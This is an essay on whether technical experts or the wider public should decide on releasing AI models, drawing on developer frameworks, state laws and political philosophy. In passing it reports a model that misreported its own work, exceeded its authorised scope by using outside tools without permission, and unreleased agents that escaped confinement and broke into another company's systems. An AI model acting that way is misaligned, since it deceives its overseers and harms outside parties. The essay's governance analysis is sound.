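# Who should decide whether an AI system is released: technical experts or a wider public

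## What a deployment decision is and who takes it now

A deployment decision is a choice about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make an AI system available, or whether to withdraw it. In most places, the company that builds the system (the developer) makes this decision. The effects reach well beyond the developer's customers. For example, a model that writes good software can also break into computers belonging to people who have never used it. Anyone whose interests a release affects is a stakeholder, whether or not they use the system. People disagree about whether technical experts should make these decisions, whether the public or the affected groups should, or whether they should divide the work between them.

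On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. However, it was better at finishing hard tasks without help, and it wrote better.

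*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Ray's report fits better with Zeff's account, in which the company turns instead to the safety of later and stronger models.

OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. Beaumont reported that Jain spoke of balancing the model's new persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A test can measure how often an agent exceeds its instructions, but not how often is too often for an agent that also gets more work done. Nobody outside the company had a vote on either the measurement or the judgement. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so there was political pressure, but no official had to approve the decision. If OpenAI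 had judged the same results tolerable, it could have launched the model in October on the same authority.

### The parts of the decision

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reached its first users in September 2026, and its launch shows how many separate choices go into one release.

OpenAI decides whether to release a model at all using a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model fails a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that create unprecedented ways of causing it. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a technical question. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6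 Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and that in expert-led tests it had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a full break-in. OpenAI concluded that the model was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

That finding did not settle whether to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI may still launch a model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company puts no number on "sufficiently". That number would be a release threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which a release is still acceptable. Experts can estimate how probable the harm is, but setting the threshold means weighing benefits to some people against dangers to others, and no one can work out how to do that just from knowing how the model works.

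Developers also choose which harms count, and OpenAI has changed its mind about this. The company defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a capability most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it announced that it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought this was a mistake. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and terms of service can address it. That is a fair point about testing, but it does not show that swaying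 an election matters less than a cyberattack. A rule that favours sudden, measurable harms will tend to leave out slow political ones, however large they are.

Timing raises the same mixture of questions. OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. Testers are the right people to ask how much they would find in another month. They are less clearly the right people to judge the effects of waiting, because a model that helps attackers also helps defenders find and repair flaws, so delay protects some people and exposes others. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must then judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.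 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that the race to the bottom was speeding up. The clause allowing these adjustments is more guarded than that suggests, though OpenAI itself still judges the overall risk.

A deployment decision also determines who gets the model. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, and within days to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. It kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. A security team can estimate which customers are likely to misuse such functions. But whoever picks the first defenders to get them also picks, in effect, whose systems get repaired first, and an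 organisation with no security staff is presumably less likely to be chosen.

Safeguards can be more or less strict. When OpenAI tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses monitoring systems to back up these refusals, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. Stricter settings stop more attacks but also block more legitimate work. OpenAI warned users that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work, and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Engineers can plot missed attacks against false alarms, but choosing a setting means deciding how much inconvenience to customers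 to accept for a given reduction in danger to other people.

A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it has published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for postponing a downloadable model in 2025. *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*, in The Hans India, quotes him as saying that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Even when withdrawal is technically easy, people may already rely on the model for their work, and somebody has to weigh their loss against the danger.

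Harm can also come before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models it was evaluating had escaped their confinement and broken into another company's systems. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and around 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, the first decision that matters to outsiders would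 come well before release.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees first run automated evaluations and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders from different functions, which determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose others.

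OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The chief executive, or a person he designates, decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. He can do so without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board oversees the chief executive and may reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until it is satisfied that the company has resolved the committee's safety concerns.

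Outside experts take part at OpenAI's invitation. The company has independent organisations test a model if it judges that the release warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask for an independent opinion on the evidence. In November 2026 the company also let four outside groups begin assessments from inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

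In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The written framework still dated from April 2025. In it OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the document before building such a model. Not For Private Gain objected that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level before that update, and that OpenAI then improvised the protections. OpenAI says it paused certain training runs for two weeks, held back some larger ones for longer, tested new protections and found them sufficient. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI did slow down but also wrote the standard while deciding whether its own model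 met it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. The one most directly relevant to releases requires the corporation's directors, in safety and security matters, to consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the non-profit's board, with power to require protective measures, including halting a release.

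The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. It is harder to tell how independent the committee is. Not For Private Gain pointed out that in September 2026 every member of the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would name a second director who would serve only the non-profit, but after ten months it had not done so. Two directors who joined both boards run companies that are OpenAI customers, which may give them a conflict of interest. The committee's members serve part-time, apparently without staff of their own. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders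 cannot tell which releases the committee may stop.

Elected and appointed officials shaped the rules on who may halt a release and on what grounds, but left the decision to OpenAI's directors. The officials' own power is to hold the company to the agreement.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Similar people make the decision at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force during 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company follows the policy, decided together whether to release a model. They had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board before going ahead. A third version, adopted in February 2026, reorganised the policy around regular risk reports and left the release decision inside the company.

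Anthropic differs in how its board is chosen. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors and is designed so that its trustees have no financial stake in the outcome. The trustees can therefore replace directors who approve reckless launches, but they do not vote on launches themselves, and the public does not choose the trustees.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish employees who report safety concerns. The Act doesn't give anyone in the state government the power to stop a release, but the attorney general can afterwards seek penalties from a developer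 that has broken the Act's rules or its own safety framework.

That last feature gives developers a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). In it, the company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that exceed its legal duties. Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the old one because it largely concerns models that OpenAI deploys externally and says the company "may" seek outside input. By both accounts, OpenAI promises less in the document that carries penalties.

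New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. New York officials will be able to punish a developer for hiding or misreporting a danger, but not to stop the release of a model.

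At the federal level, a 2026 executive order deals with the government's access to models before release. This access is valuable because officials can test a model and raise objections, rather than learning what it can do when everyone else does. But access doesn't give them the power to approve releases, so the developer can still go ahead over their objections, whatever the political consequences. Making private companies wait for a licence would take a statute, because an executive order directs federal agencies. Congress has bills before it that would require a licence but has passed none.

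The European Union is the main exception among these jurisdictions. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a serious risk, and can fine a developer that refuses. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model.

### Who else could decide, and what a say amounts to

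Proposals to change these arrangements would give more say in the decision to one of four groups. Two of these groups are technical experts, who have specialist knowledge of how AI systems work, how to test them or how they cause harm. Employed experts work for the developer whose system they judge. Independent experts work for someone else, many of them for outside evaluators, which are organisations that test a developer's systems or review its safety claims. The third group is officials, who are elected or appointed and answer to voters directly or indirectly. The fourth is the public and affected groups, who can take part through surveys, referendums, representatives or deliberative assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually drawn by lot, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

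The person who has the final word at OpenAI fits none of these descriptions. A chief executive may know a great deal about AI, but his authority comes from his post in the company. Experts employed by the company advise, but an executive decides, so the existing system is not quite the rule of experts that its critics sometimes take it for.

Two ideas from political philosophy, deference and legitimacy, help to separate the arguments. Deference means accepting another person's judgement on a question because that person is better placed to answer it, as most people do with a structural engineer. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or affects others, and someone can make the correct decision without having that right. OpenAI may have been entirely correct about GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but one can still ask what entitled it to decide for everyone else. People can also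 defer to experts on how a model behaves without agreeing to live under an epistocracy, the philosophical term for a system that distributes political power according to knowledge.

It also matters whether people are consulted or given a vote. Developers already consult widely. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) describes the Frontier Risk Council, which OpenAI announced in December 2025, as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. Its members can inform a decision and perhaps change it, but the company remains free to disregard their advice. The Safety Advisory Group has formal standing but is in much the same position. A vote counts towards the outcome even if the voter persuades no one.

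A veto gives its holder more power than a vote to stop a release, but no power to bring one about. The Safety and Security Committee can hold a model back, but under the powers made public so far it cannot order a launch or insist that a hospital get access before a bank does. Giving affected groups a veto would therefore protect them from releases they fear but not help those waiting for a release they need. A patient group that wanted a medical model sooner would need a vote on timing and access, or an official with the power to set them.

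## The case for leaving the decision to technical experts

People who have to live with a dangerous decision want whoever makes it to be competent. Jason Brennan, an American political philosopher, built an argument against equal voting on this wish in *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins with three juries. One ignores the evidence and flips a coin, another convicts because its members believe a conspiracy theory, and the third takes a bribe. Each defendant has a complaint even if he is guilty, because the jurors had power over his liberty and did not use it competently or honestly. Brennan generalises from such cases to what he calls the competence principle, which holds that it is presumptively unjust to take someone's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith.

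Brennan thinks that electorates often resemble the incompetent juries. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study the issues, yet the result binds everybody. He therefore explores several forms of epistocracy. In one, people who pass a test of political knowledge get extra votes. In another, a council of well-informed citizens can veto laws but not pass them. He favours such schemes only if they would work better than democracy in practice.

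Brennan was writing about elections, but his principle also fits the release of an AI system well. A customer who distrusts a model can decline to buy it, but a patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using that model never had the choice. She therefore has at least as strong a claim to a competent decision as the defendant has. The relevant facts are also easy to misread. At GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's cyberattack tests, an attacker who tried twenty times would get through at least once about 83% of the time if the attempts were independent. A specialist would add that they are not independent, that monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying, and that some of the help that gets through is useless. Even with good intentions, someone who can't follow this reasoning could easily approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

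The competence principle can exclude people from the decision, but it doesn't determine who should make it. It excludes a chief executive who doesn't understand the test results, just as it excludes a voter who doesn't. It also excludes an expert who understands them but decides in bad faith, like a juror who knows the law but takes a bribe. Evidence is needed to establish how much a salary or shares bias an expert, but Brennan's argument gives no special standing to experts who work for the developer.

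Brennan's argument about voter ignorance is strong against holding a referendum on each release, but a good deal weaker against an assembly that takes expert advice. One voter among 150 million has almost no reason to learn about browser flaws, whereas a member of a hundred-person deliberative assembly has a real chance of affecting the outcome, several days to study, and specialists to question.

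*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight "traps", or arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. It also accepts that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. This suggests testing each argument for expert control by asking whether it rests on a misconception or describes a real drawback of giving the public a say.

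In her forthcoming book *Democratizing AI*, Annette Zimmermann, the paper's first author, describes a mistake she calls "AI exceptionalism". Many people assume that AI is uniquely complex, and that ordinary citizens therefore cannot form an opinion about its future. Her point is a good one, because legislatures regulate medicines and nuclear power stations although few legislators are pharmacologists or physicists. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, observes that small groups of experts have historically governed new technologies with little public input, but argues that AI's reach into healthcare, employment and justice calls for wider involvement. These positions are compatible, since a technology can affect people's lives unusually widely without being unusually hard to discuss.

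However, the charge of exceptionalism doesn't solve the problem of the refusal rate, because people can have sensible views about how much danger to accept and still misread a test. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper about AI in public spaces, responds to the complaint that citizens lack expertise by giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and having experts work within those limits. This is reasonable, but it concedes the technical part of the decision to the experts. Brennan's argument therefore supports having competent people judge the evidence, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone else from deciding which risks are worth taking.

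### Evidence that few people can safely see

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attack by quantum computers.

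A public body deciding whether to release one of these models would want to know which algorithms are weak, how much computing power an attack needs, and how easily a user could get the model to carry one out. An attacker would want the same information, and even the name of an algorithm would show rivals where to look.

Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. If every person who sees the evidence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 1% for a group of ten and about 63% for a group of a thousand. So the more dangerous a discovery is, the fewer people can safely examine it, and public scrutiny is weakest for the releases that could do the most harm.

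But secrecy only limits how many people see the evidence, and those people need not work for the companies. The ten readers could be government cryptographers, academics with security clearance, or citizens sworn to secrecy as jurors sometimes are. In this case officials did see it. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. Outsiders have more reason to trust its confirmation than the companies' own assurance, because the agency isn't selling a model.

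The public can also settle some of the question without seeing the secret. For example, people can decide whether a company should be allowed to sell a model that can break widely used encryption before banks and hospitals have moved to safer standards. They need to know roughly what such a model could do and how long the move will take, but not how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they now plan to make their own switch in the first half of 2027, so people can discuss the timetable openly.

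Secrecy also weakens the case for leaving the decision to experts. If only a small group can see the evidence, outsiders cannot find the group's mistakes and have more trouble knowing whether its members deserve deference the next time.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A developer can release a model to millions of people within days, while a public process usually takes months. In an essay for Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, Zimmermann describes the objection she kept encountering while writing her book. According to this objection, democratic constituencies tend to move slowly but can also change course capriciously, and polarised ones may ignore scientific and technical expertise.

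The European Union's AI Act shows how legislation can lag behind AI releases. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that barely dealt with them. The Act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. However, DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that this speed is a reason to start public debate earlier, because companies will already have set the norms by default if it starts only after a release.

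The argument from speed is strongest in emergencies. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, someone has to shut it down within hours. The engineers who run the system are best placed to do that, and no assembly could act in time. But this supports letting experts stop a system quickly, not letting them launch one quickly. An engineer who suspends a model by mistake can switch it back on the next day, with some disruption to users, whereas publishing a model's weights is permanent.

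Developers can also delay launches when they want to, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A rival may gain if one company waits alone, but a rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that advantage. A slow public process can still govern fast decisions if it sets the rules beforehand. Parliaments, for example, set speed limits that police officers apply in seconds. A legislature or an assembly could likewise spend a year deciding what probability of serious harm to tolerate, and experts could then apply that threshold to each new model in a week.

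A weakness of that reply is that models change quickly, so last year's rule may not cover this year's danger. Somebody then has to decide a case the rule-makers never considered, and the experts are the natural people to do it, at least until the rule-makers catch up. A rule that makes delay the default in such cases would limit the experts' discretion.

### Himmelreich's five objections to wider participation

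The political philosopher Himmelreich (2022) makes the most systematic case against adding public participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from development and design to deployment. He wants existing democratic institutions to work better instead. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) point out in *Beyond Participatory AI* that, despite his title, he does not oppose democratic AI and even endorses a deliberative approach to governing it. He denies only that more participation is necessarily better. He does not want companies to be in charge, so people who quote him in defence of a developer's right to decide have misread him.

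Himmelreich asks why AI should need democratic approval. Participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions, he argues, so its supporters have to justify it. He considers three possible justifications: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in a system of cooperation. In his view, AI provides none of these by itself. An algorithm in a courtroom is coercive because courts are coercive. Where AI seems to have pervasive effects, the institutions using it produce them. And AI does not bring people into cooperative systems they weren't already part of. He concludes that the case for participation is weak.

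Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of the systems that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on. They admit that this sense of coercion is broader than usual. It is probably too broad, since nobody can easily opt out of electricity or accounting standards either, and few people want public assemblies to decide on those. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, give a better reply by disputing the claim about pervasive effects. Without their algorithms, social networks and search engines could not exist, let alone shape millions of lives, so it makes little sense to attribute these effects to an earlier institution.

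Himmelreich's objection is weaker still when the decision is whether to release a very capable model. A court that buys a sentencing tool already has power over the defendant, but releasing a model that can break into computers exposes strangers to a danger that no court, employer or agency was imposing on them before. Somebody has to answer to those strangers for the risk. That doesn't prove they need a vote, because drivers also endanger strangers and the law deals with them well enough.

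Himmelreich's next objection is that democratising AI would be redundant, because it would overlap with existing governance structures. Voters choose the legislators who pass laws, and regulators and courts apply those laws to AI as to everything else. Wielinga and Buijsman respond that laws leave many important choices open. They give the example of a law that permits only generative AI systems that watermark their output. Passing it would not mean that the public had decided to let companies replace translators with such systems.

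This reply only partly succeeds, because every law leaves choices open, and a legislature that leaves a matter alone has sometimes reasonably decided that private people should settle it. But a process that could stop a release would not be redundant, since Congress, California and New York have not given officials that power. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, adds that existing institutions are slow, often lack technical expertise, and are vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

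Himmelreich could accept all of this, because he wants those institutions improved. The gap in the law shows that current arrangements are inadequate, but a well-staffed regulator could fill it as well as a citizens' assembly could. So the redundancy objection fails as a defence of current arrangements, but supporters of direct participation still have to answer it by saying what an assembly would do that a good regulator could not.

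The objection to public participation that is hardest to dismiss is that it takes resources, and the people it is supposed to help have the fewest. Himmelreich, quoted by Wielinga and Buijsman, writes that the most marginalised lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital", or the freedom to organise effectively. A consultation open to everyone will tend to attract people with free time, and the developer can then present their views as those of the public. Wielinga and Buijsman also discuss the worry that institutions use marginalised people's knowledge without giving them much in return. They cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who likens this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be more accessible.

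Several writers have tried to answer this. Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants and asking them to help control AI systems rather than design them, because design takes more of their labour and mostly serves the developer. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody. *The urban right to AI* recommends scaling participation to the risk and comparing its cost with the cost of harmful deployments. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) claims that for several critical areas of decision-making, democratic processes cost companies substantially less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up under antitrust law, or losing the public's trust. That claim is plausible for a company that would otherwise face a scandal, but a company that expects to avoid one has little reason to believe it.

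A frontier developer could easily afford to pay a hundred people $200 a day to meet for six days, which would come to $120,000 before travel and staff. Payment helps a cleaner who would otherwise lose her wages, but it does much less for someone who cannot leave a sick parent, or who has learned that officials don't listen to people like her. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that some people who depend on unemployment benefits will be unable to take part, and that someone will have to represent their interests in another way.

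*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) proposes indirect democratic oversight for much the same reason: more direct participation could be too costly and would burden citizens heavily. Himmelreich's argument about cost therefore holds for open consultations and for any scheme in which the public considers every release. It is much weaker against a paid assembly, chosen by lot, that meets once to recommend a rule.

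Himmelreich also calls participation "morally myopic". Participants concentrate on the decision in front of them and overlook its effects elsewhere, so popular oversight produces what he calls "popular oversights", along with moral problems of its own. He notes that software crosses borders so easily that the society living under AI is a global one, and an assembly of Americans might approve a model's release without considering people in Kenya. But a panel of engineers could do the same, and OpenAI's own criteria for which harms to track already tend to leave out slow political ones. The risk of shortsightedness is a reason to be careful about who sits on any small body, but it doesn't favour experts over anyone else.

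Himmelreich's remaining objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that led people to ask for it, such as discriminatory hiring software. Lin explains that Himmelreich relies mainly on two conceptions of democracy, one that reduces it to competitive elections and another that treats it as a fair way of adding up preferences. On either one, a majority can outvote the people whom the software harms. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a process that effectively represented oppressed groups would probably help, though they accept that there may be better remedies. They also think that people have a claim to be heard whether or not it improves the result. Himmelreich's objection holds against simple majority voting, but he would need a different argument against a process that guarantees places to the affected groups and makes the decision-makers answer them.

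He recommends making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For releases, this would presumably mean a public agency with its own specialists, under officials whom voters can eventually remove. Technical experts would do much of the agency's work, but they would work for the public. None of his five objections supports leaving the decision to a developer's staff.

### What sort of experts the case requires

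These arguments justify expert control over releases only if people outside the field can identify the experts. Doctors have licences and structural engineers have professional exams, but no comparable qualification exists for judging whether an AI model is safe to release. The job also spans several fields. Someone who can find a flaw in a browser may know little about biological viruses, and neither kind of knowledge helps much in predicting how a model will affect lonely teenagers. If the developer's leadership appoints the experts, as OpenAI's does for its Safety Advisory Group, outsiders have to trust the leadership's choice before they can trust the experts' judgement.

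The experts must also be better than the alternatives at judging the question at hand, which is an empirical matter. They should be compared with officials or assembly members who have heard several specialists disagree and can then ask what the disagreement is about. An advantage over these people is harder to show than the advantage a specialist has over a randomly chosen voter in understanding a cybersecurity test.

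Finally, the experts must be free to refuse a release. This matters even if the only goal is to get the right answer, because an approval carries little information if the expert would have given it anyway. Suppose that one model in ten is too dangerous to release. An expert under pressure approves 95% of the safe models and 90% of the dangerous ones, so her approval lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9.5%. An equally skilled expert who is free to refuse also approves 95% of the safe models but only 20% of the dangerous ones, so her approval lowers the chance to about 2.3%. To be that useful, an expert needs protection from dismissal, and the chief executive must not be able to simply overrule her refusal.

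## The case for giving the public and affected groups the decision

Even an expert who is competent, recognisable as an expert and free to refuse a release needs something that entitles her to decide for everyone else. In *Democratic Authority*, the American political philosopher David Estlund (2008) argues that her knowledge can't give her that right. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone may rule because she would rule well. People sensibly defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would wrong him even if he needed the operation. Strangers endangered by an AI release are in much the same position as that patient, since nobody has asked for their consent.

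Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which decisions those are, and those people should therefore have authority over the rest. He accepts the first two claims but not the third. A defender of public control who follows him can accept that specialists understand a cybersecurity test better than the average voter does.

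Estlund rejects the conclusion that those who know best should rule, because he thinks nobody may rule others by force without a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept. Some views don't qualify as reasonable, such as the belief that one race should rule another, but many mistaken views do. Estlund argues that even if the pope had a direct line to God, a state could not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because the atheists' disagreement would be reasonable even though they were wrong.

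Any list of experts can be suspected of bias. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people govern well, but argues that educated people may also share traits that damage their judgement more than education improves it. Even if Mill's defenders corrected the group for race, class and gender, a reasonable person could still suspect a bias that nobody has measured or even thought of. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a post on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund adds that he need not share this suspicion, only show that a reasonable citizen could, given the history of such groups.

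A government could let a panel of fifty leading AI researchers make the final decision on releases, and could balance the panel by sex, nationality and employer. But people often go into AI because they find it exciting, and a citizen could reasonably suspect that this makes them too tolerant of its dangers. Another could suspect that specialists in catastrophic risk overestimate that risk.

These suspicions are much less reasonable when the question is technical. It is hard to deny that someone who has found a hundred browser flaws is good at finding them. Estlund is writing about wisdom in deciding what ought to be done, so he doesn't object to a panel reporting how often a model's safeguards fail, but he does challenge its right to declare that failure rate tolerable for everyone.

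Estlund also cares about getting good decisions. He points out that if only fairness mattered, governments could replace elections with coin flips, since nobody would have more influence than anyone else. Of the arrangements that reasonable people could accept, he favours the one that produces the best decisions.

Critics doubt that Estlund's requirement rules out as much as he thinks. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that it is compatible with giving some people more votes. Brennan admits in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that epistocracy seems to fail the requirement, but considers it less unjust than letting incompetent voters hold power over others. Reasonable people might also reject democracy, but Estlund replies that a majority rules a minority only on the decision at hand, whereas unequal votes put some people permanently under others, which needs its own justification.

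*Authority and Expertise* makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on the requirement. Obeying an expert makes sense if it corrects for a person's own unreliability, but it can't do that if deciding to obey raises very similar problems. Someone who can't judge whether a model is safe may be no better at judging which of two experts to follow when they disagree.

None of this counts against experts whom voters have put in charge. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy produces rule by more knowledgeable people, and that Estlund's objections don't apply to it. His argument applies only to experts who would rule because of their credentials alone.

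However, Estlund developed his theory for states, and he limits his requirement to force backed by violence or prison. A developer that releases a model does not order anyone to do anything. Strictly speaking, the requirement applies to a law that stops a release, because that law threatens the developer with penalties. To apply the requirement to the developer, one must add the premise that exposing people to serious danger needs a justification just as commanding them does. That premise is plausible, but the argument then depends on whether a decision affects people rather than whether it rules them.

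### A say for everyone affected

Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea that affected people should take part in a decision back at least to the Roman law of Justinian: "what touches all must be approved by all". He argues that having a say in the decisions that shape their lives lets people govern themselves together, and that without it they are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. *Position* (2025) applies this idea to AI. It claims a "Right to AI" for every person and community that AI systems affect, and recommends that stakeholders oversee the systems. It argues that participation balances efficiency and legitimacy better than leaving matters to the market or the state.

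Wielinga and Buijsman base the principle on how people should treat one another, so it doesn't depend on affected people making better decisions. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that a just society lets people help determine the conditions under which they act. On this view, even if OpenAI made the right decision every time, everyone else would still depend on its goodwill.

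They also cite a 2019 experiment in which Lee and colleagues had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of them changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard, but acknowledge that the participants may have found that they couldn't improve on the result. If people find a decision fairer because they could have changed it, a developer has a reason to offer consultations that only look as though they could change something. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore require decision-makers to be willing to act on what they hear.

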